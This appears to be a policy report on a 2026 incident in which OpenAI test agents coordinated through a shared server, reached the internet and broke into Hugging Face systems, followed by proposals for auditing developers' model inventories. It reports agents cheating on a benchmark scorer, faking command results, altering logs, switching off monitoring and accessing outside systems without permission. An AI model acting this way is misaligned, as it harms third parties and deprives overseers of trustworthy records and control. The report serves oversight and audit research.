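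The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a file it needed. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, but others found the notes and started leaving their own. Agents also found ways onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this behavior in late May.

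Two more warnings followed during tests. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared server as a message board, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the server. An alert the next day led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the server offline, removed the agents' access and made repairs. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand that agents had been working together. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

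By the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access. Some thought Hugging Face might have material that would help with the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. When it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, it had already gone to the police but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted it to investigate. OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July.

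OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of learning of it, but nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

### The Australian websites and the length of the delays

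California alleges that in June, OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article does not identify the models, what they were doing or when OpenAI found out, so it is impossible to tell from the allegation whether the models had missed a review.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit also cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This is a clearer case of internal deployment than the Hugging Face intrusion, and it affects how far an auditor can trust a firm's logs.

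| Episode | Stage | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model posts its results on GitHub | Test, during a period of internal use | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | 20 July |
| Agents leave messages for one another | Training | From 12 May | Late May | August |
| Agents access Australian government websites (alleged) | Unclear | June | Unclear | By 16 November |
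| Agents break into Hugging Face | Test | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Agents are able to switch off monitoring | Internal deployment | Unclear | Unclear | Early October |

OpenAI's shortest known delay before publishing was for the one episode in which a victim had already published its own account. Where nobody outside the company had complained, OpenAI took more than two months. Five episodes are too few to prove that outside pressure caused the difference, and OpenAI also had good reason to investigate before publishing.

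### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets requirements for models used inside the company as well as for releases. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), a model rated "high" for cybersecurity needs tighter security and, if OpenAI uses it heavily for internal research, protection against it deceiving people or working against its developers. A "critical" rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

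A model qualifies for the critical rating if it can independently find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, both thought the unreleased model appeared to meet this definition. Johnson pointed out that the model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

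He also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the model may not have used any of the most serious kind. When Nolan asked whether the models were critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. It later rated Astra critical, but Astra is a different model, so that rating doesn't settle whether these models were.

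OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 a high rating, and the critics have a simpler argument about the safeguards for that rating. In February, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the internal safeguards because it could not work independently for long periods. Johnson replied in July that the model behind the Hugging Face attack clearly could do so.

Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board during the July tests. OpenAI could answer that these safeguards apply only to large-scale internal use, and that few of its staff used the unreleased model. Whether the use was large-scale depends on whether one counts people or agents, and the same question would arise under the state laws that refer to using a model "extensively". Counting agents seems more sensible when the danger comes from what the models do without people.

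OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of models doing a large majority of its internal coding work, and of many models in training, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate already knowing the details of the attack, so monitors might do less well against an unfamiliar one.

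OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. This rule is easier to apply than one limited to internal deployment, because staff don't have to decide whether a session is a test or real work.

### Employees' warnings

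Some employees had raised this problem months earlier. The New York Times reported that two of them emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the two employees, executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and OpenAI added no security measures.

The newspaper saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than memory alone. OpenAI's later admission about its monitors is also consistent with the complaint. But the employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew about the company's other precautions. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

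Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The warnings show that people inside the company can see a weakness long before the Attorney General or a customer could. They concerned monitoring, so they don't show that anyone skipped a model's review.

### How investigators reconstructed the events

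OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out part of what had happened by comparing records that each had kept separately. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its records.

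OpenAI also had its security alerts, a preserved copy of the shared server's storage, and transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its main findings.

Finding every copy of the model was harder. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that involved the family of models behind the attack. OpenAI then identified another checkpoint (a saved state of a model) from the same family, which was getting little use, and shut it down on 29 July. It may have overlooked this checkpoint on a list, or it may have had no complete list. Either way, OpenAI missed it at first despite having every reason to be thorough, so a routine inventory could easily miss a rarely used variant too.

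METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also investigated and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them data from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that OpenAI did not pay for the work.

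They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make their answers look honest, because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had found the answers. The most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

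Some of the records were unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately made a command's result look different from what had happened. The cases the investigators saw were all obvious trials. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful changes to that source. An auditor who received only the altered logs might have reached the wrong conclusion.

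The investigators also had trouble getting a complete set of transcripts. According to METR (2026), they noted gaps in the data in their second report, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set on 15 and 16 August. It helped that they could tell that data was missing and that OpenAI agreed to provide it, but a regulator might not be able to count on either.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also limited their work to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators could not trace the behaviour back to the training runs in May. They did not assess whether OpenAI had reviewed the models properly.

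Readers criticised these limits in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Some objected that the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They also objected that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. One reader argued against calling the work independent, because OpenAI controlled access and could redact the result. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but reveal little about how OpenAI decides which models may run.

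### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. On 29 September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, in San Francisco, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

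In the lawsuit, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value the unsafe testing had.

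According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this exceeds what OpenAI has disclosed publicly and what outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The number also doesn't show how many models were involved, since one model could have caused most of the cases, or dozens of variants could have caused one or two each.

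The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI did not answer detailed questions about the incidents. If that is true, the state does not know the full extent of the problem either.

Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address it, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

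California is asking for court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Even so, the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

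An older agreement may be more useful for finding unreviewed models. When Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, OpenAI made binding commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The exact wording needs checking, because it comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of a Politico report. If "each model" includes internal ones, the state could ask for the committee's dated decisions and compare them with every model OpenAI has run since. Any model without a decision would be unreviewed in the strict sense.

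### Other developers

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to The New York Times. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic's cases became public on 30 July and involved misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models was internal. The public therefore learned of Anthropic's earliest tests of this kind about three months after they took place, a longer delay than in OpenAI's Hugging Face case.

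Reviewing past activity can reveal incidents that monitoring missed. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had accessed the internet despite new safeguards, and a review found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. A company may therefore disclose more incidents because it is searching harder, or none because it has not searched.

### Where the rules on internal models fall short

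Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how American and European rules treat internal systems, and the events of 2026 illustrate all of them. First, the rules are unclear about which internal systems they cover. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test of a model that few employees used, so a duty triggered by extensive internal use might never have applied. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought the attack would not have counted as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

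The second gap is that firms assess a system at one point in time, but the system keeps changing. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. A reviewer who examined the model early in that run could have written an accurate, reassuring report that no longer described the model by the end.

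The third is that regulators know much less than the firm does. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the state could not say how complete it was. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries about internal risk, which could help narrow this gap. But Transformer found that a single adviser in the Office of Emergency Services reviews them, and that lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish them after companies objected.

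According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that developers systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least checking the investigations. To help find missing reviews, each log entry would also need to record the exact version of the model, what it was doing and which assessment had cleared it for that purpose. The log would still omit any unreviewed model that had not yet caused an incident.

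## Audits that reconcile model lists with computing records and logs

Even if a model that skipped its review never causes an incident, it takes up storage and runs on chips that someone pays for. An auditor can look for models in records that the firm keeps for other purposes, then check whether each one is in the firm's model inventory. Until 2026, American guidance called for banks' auditors to check inventories for completeness but didn't explain how. AI developers should be easier to check than banks, because a frontier model, unlike a spreadsheet, can't run unnoticed on one analyst's laptop.

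### Building a second list

The auditor first asks for the inventory as it stood on a fixed date and keeps a copy, so that nobody can add a forgotten model after the audit begins. Names are a poor basis for matching because a single name can cover several versions, and one model can be described in several ways, as OpenAI did with an unreleased model it described in three different ways in 2026. Each entry should therefore include a digital fingerprint of the weight files, along with the settings, the date of first use and the review the firm is relying on.

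The auditor then builds a second list from other records, which should come from the engineers who run the computers, the finance department or an outside cloud company rather than from the safety team that compiled the inventory.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Who trained or retrained a model, when, and on how many chips | Variants that need no training, such as one with a filter switched off |
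| Stored weights | Saved versions, including ones that staff rarely use | Deleted versions and copies kept elsewhere |
| Serving endpoints | Which models are answering requests, and with what settings | Models that researchers run directly, without an endpoint |
| Access permissions | Which teams can use an unreleased model | Shared accounts, and whether anyone used the access |
| Computing bills | Rented computing that no team mentioned | Which model ran, and anything on chips the firm owns |

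One record can often fill a gap in another. Suppose a team switches off a reviewed model's filter for questions about biological weapons and gives 20 colleagues access. Nobody trained anything, so the training records don't show the change, but the auditor can find it in the endpoint's settings and the new permissions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists models that an auditor could overlook, such as previews for partners, versions retrained for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. It uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the flagship product, finding it well controlled and assuming the same of everything else. A developer may also send custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. That version would not appear among the developer's endpoints or on its bills, so the auditor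 would need the contract or a record of the transfer to find it.

### Matching in both directions

Suppose the firm with 40 variants a year lists 37 in its inventory. The auditor finds 38 in the other records, and 35 of those are also in the inventory. Three variants are therefore missing from the inventory and two from the other records.

Suppose an audit finds three models in the computing logs that are missing from the developer's list, and two on the list that are missing from the logs. The three may be unreviewed. The two also matter, because they show that the auditor's records are incomplete. They may have run on rented chips whose logs the auditor never received, in which case an undeclared model could have run there too.

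These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many variants are on neither list. If being missing from one list doesn't make a variant more likely to be missing from the other, the estimate is 3 × 2 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. That assumption is doubtful, so the estimate may be too low. If a team runs its model on a forgotten server and never tells the safety staff, the model will probably be missing from both lists.

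Training also leaves many checkpoints that nobody ever uses. If the auditor counted each one as an unreviewed model, the real gaps in review would be hard to see. It is better to start with the checkpoints that an endpoint loaded or that people outside the training team could open.

The auditor then looks for a review or exemption for each unmatched variant and records a gap if there is neither. A review counts only if it covers the variant's fingerprint and settings and ended before the variant was first used. The first request in the endpoint's log is better evidence of the date of first use than a launch announcement. An exemption needs a rule that allows it, a reason and a dated signature. If the firm claims that a model was only being tested, the auditor can check whether the model answered requests from anyone except the testers.

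If the auditor finds neither a review nor an exemption, the firm should get a chance to produce one. The auditor should check the creation date of any document the firm then produces. The auditor should also check at least a sample of the matched variants, because an inventory entry may cite the review of an older version.

### Accounting for 1,000,000 chip-hours

A chip-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Suppose a cluster of about 1,400 chips logs 1,000,000 chip-hours in a month, and work on declared models accounts for 930,000 of them. Auditors would then need to find out what the other 70,000, or 7%, were used for.

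Most of them may be innocent. Training runs crash and start again from a saved copy, and researchers try ideas that they abandon within a day. The auditor might go through the job records and find this:

| Explanation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Repeating work lost in failed training runs | 28,000 |
| Chips that teams reserved and left idle | 15,000 |
| Generating artificial training data | 12,000 |
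| Abandoned experiments | 9,000 |
| Still unexplained | 6,000 |

The last 6,000 chip-hours could come from one eight-chip server running an undeclared model all month, or from 64 chips working for almost four days. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it might be plenty to retrain an existing one to refuse fewer requests. The auditor should ask which accounts started the jobs, which weights they loaded and whether they saved new ones.

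At a bigger developer, a small percentage of unexplained computing can be enough to train a large model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a chip-hour is about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, and the original gap of 70,000 chip-hours is about 10^23. A developer with 100 times as much computing and the same 7% gap would have about 10^25 unexplained operations, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Auditors should therefore limit unexplained computing by number of operations, not by percentage.

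The log's total needs checking too. If purchase records show that the firm has 1,600 chips in this cluster, the chips could have provided 1,152,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, which is 152,000 more than the log shows. Broken or unused chips might account for the difference, and the electricity bill would help confirm that.

Some of the 930,000 explained hours may also be assigned to the wrong model, because an engineer could record an undeclared variant's hours under a declared model's budget, on purpose or by accident. The auditor can catch some of these cases by randomly sampling the explained jobs and checking the fingerprints of their saved weights against the inventory.

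Brundage and colleagues call this work compute accounting. They point out that a firm unable to account for its own computing may be misleading its auditors or may not know everything its staff are doing.

### Finding 4 endpoints among 400

Suppose a firm has 400 endpoints and 4 of them run unreviewed models. Tracing each endpoint to its review takes time, so the auditor checks a random sample of 60. The probability of finding at least one of the four is:

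P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of endpoints, K is the number running unreviewed models, n is the size of the sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that the sample misses all four, which happens when they all fall among the 340 endpoints that the auditor leaves out:

P = 1 − (340 × 339 × 338 × 337) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.48

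An auditor who checks 15% of the endpoints will therefore miss every unreviewed model slightly more than half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to check 211 endpoints, more than half of them. If only one endpoint ran an unreviewed model, the auditor would need to check 380. A clean sample of 60 is also weak evidence that no endpoint runs an unreviewed model, because it would occur about one time in five even if there were 10 unreviewed models among the 400.

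Random samples usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. A program can easily compare the fingerprints of the models behind all 400 endpoints with the inventory. The auditor can then examine the endpoints that don't match, along with risky ones such as those with safeguards switched off, and randomly sample the rest.

The calculation assumes that the auditor samples from all running endpoints. If the auditor instead samples from the firm's own list, and that list contains only the 396 reviewed endpoints, K is zero, the fraction equals 1 and P is zero. Even checking all 396 would not uncover an undeclared model.

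### Logs that are harder to alter

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the records. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered some activity logs, and a dishonest firm could do the same more carefully.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. For each new entry, the computer calculates a fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone later deletes the record of a training job, the next fingerprint no longer matches. The firm could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later fingerprints, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every night. The outsider learns nothing about the jobs, but can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the log.

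This method can't prevent a false entry or reveal a job that was never logged. To detect either, an auditor would need evidence of what the chips did. Brundage and colleagues mention "proof of training" as one possibility. In one version, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and keep the data used between saves. The auditor would rerun a few intervals and check that the results matched the saved copies. That would be good evidence that a declared run produced a declared model, but it wouldn't rule out a second, undeclared run on other chips.

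They also propose hardware attestation, in which chips certify what they are running. It could cover undeclared work if every chip took part, so the auditor would still need a complete list of chips. Their strictest plan includes unannounced inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

Much of this is still a plan. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues sorted audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

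| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Undeclared models it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | None |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | None |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Those from major training runs |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Also those from small hidden runs, and copies without safeguards |

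They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but considered both dates uncertain and their cost estimates very uncertain.

They are probably too pessimistic about level 2, where the auditor would already receive records of how the firm allocated its computing and samples of its training logs. Those records may not expose a firm determined to hide a model, but they should often reveal one that somebody forgot to declare. An auditor could use ordinary logs to start looking for honest omissions, like the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026.

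### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois's compulsory yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster, the audit report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the rules or materially deviated from them, how good its internal controls are, how the auditor worked, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

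Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini refer only to the Act's framework requirements. The narrower reading might leave out the quarterly summaries of internal risk. On either reading, the auditor should check whether the developer kept its promise to review models before release or extensive internal use.

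Morrison Foerster's account of the law doesn't mention a model inventory or a completeness test, but an auditor would have good grounds for one. Skadden notes that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and follow generally accepted auditing standards. If a control is supposed to catch every model, it's hard to judge without checking whether it missed any. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A developer might argue that its computing bills aren't necessary, so the state could help by naming job logs and endpoint records as examples of materials that are.

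The auditor won't get a list of models from the state. Starting in 2027, large developers must register with Illinois and renew every year, but as in New York, they don't have to name their models.

The state will also see less than the auditor does. The developer must send the state a redacted copy of the report and publish that copy with a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. How this retention rule would work for an internal model is unclear, because the Illinois General Assembly's pre-enactment text defines "deploy" as California's law does, so a model that only staff use would never count as deployed.

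### California's approved auditors

California has passed two laws about AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Under the first, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law sets no date for the first designation.

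The final law gives developers very little legal protection for passing an audit. If it gave more, an audit would start to look like firm-level approval. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the law, publishing criteria for auditors also doesn't amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary.

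The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft that went much further. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model, though the person suing could have tried to prove otherwise. Even this draft tied the protection to a particular model or application, so a court would have had to find out whether the version that caused the harm was the certified one. Under the final law, the state approves auditors rather than developers, and a developer can choose whether to use one.

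The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. The full text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years and lets the public report misconduct.

The most useful rule for finding missing models requires an auditor to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who needed the job logs and never received them would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

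### What developers have promised and what they have allowed

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No one can enforce it in court. Illinois will accept a federal scheme in place of its own audit only if the scheme's audit requirements are at least as strict, so the accord probably wouldn't qualify.

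Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who works alongside staff may hear about a new variant months before an annual auditor would. But evaluators who can't search the job logs would still depend on what people tell them. Each company could make its commitment easier to judge by publishing which records its evaluators may read and whether they need permission to publish their findings.

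Most outsiders have had much less access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. In a few collaborations, government institutes could see more, such as a model's reasoning or internal documents.

They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. METR and Redwood Research later saw internal OpenAI transcripts, but only to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Each of these projects covered particular systems, one report or one incident, and none checked whether a developer's list of models was complete.

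### Confidentiality, cost and independence

Reconciling records requires less access to sensitive material than testing a model does. The auditor needs dates, chip counts, account names and model fingerprints, but usually doesn't need the weights, the training data or customers' messages. Job logs can still reveal the size and timing of a developer's next model, which competitors would like to know.

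Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or use monitored laptops, and that sensitive material be divided among them. Dividing the material works better for model tests than for a reconciliation, which requires someone to see both lists in full. Technical methods of protecting secrets are at an early stage. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in public use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the developer.

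The cost looks manageable for large developers. A $1 million audit would take less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that Illinois's rule covers. But investigations can cost more than their budgets suggest. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Repeating a reconciliation would probably cost less than doing the first one, because the firm could reuse the programs that collect and match the records.

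Public oversight of auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register. That could pay for five to ten level 2 audits at the lowest estimated price per audit. The state may charge auditors fees to cover the register's cost.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. California's AB 1405 has similar rules, but lawmakers weakened one. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job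 there during the audit.

Unpaid work can also involve a conflict of interest. OpenAI provided METR's $400,000 of access for free. Brundage launched AVERI, the institute that led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, to promote independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage describes these donors as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability, but they could also own shares in companies that AVERI writes about. Several other contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business if audits became common.

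Brundage and colleagues want to replace the direct payment of auditors by the companies they audit, and to create a public body that inspects the auditors' work. This body could check a reconciliation more easily than a judgment that a model is safe enough. It could keep the records, have a second auditor repeat the matching, and see whether both auditors found the same missing models.
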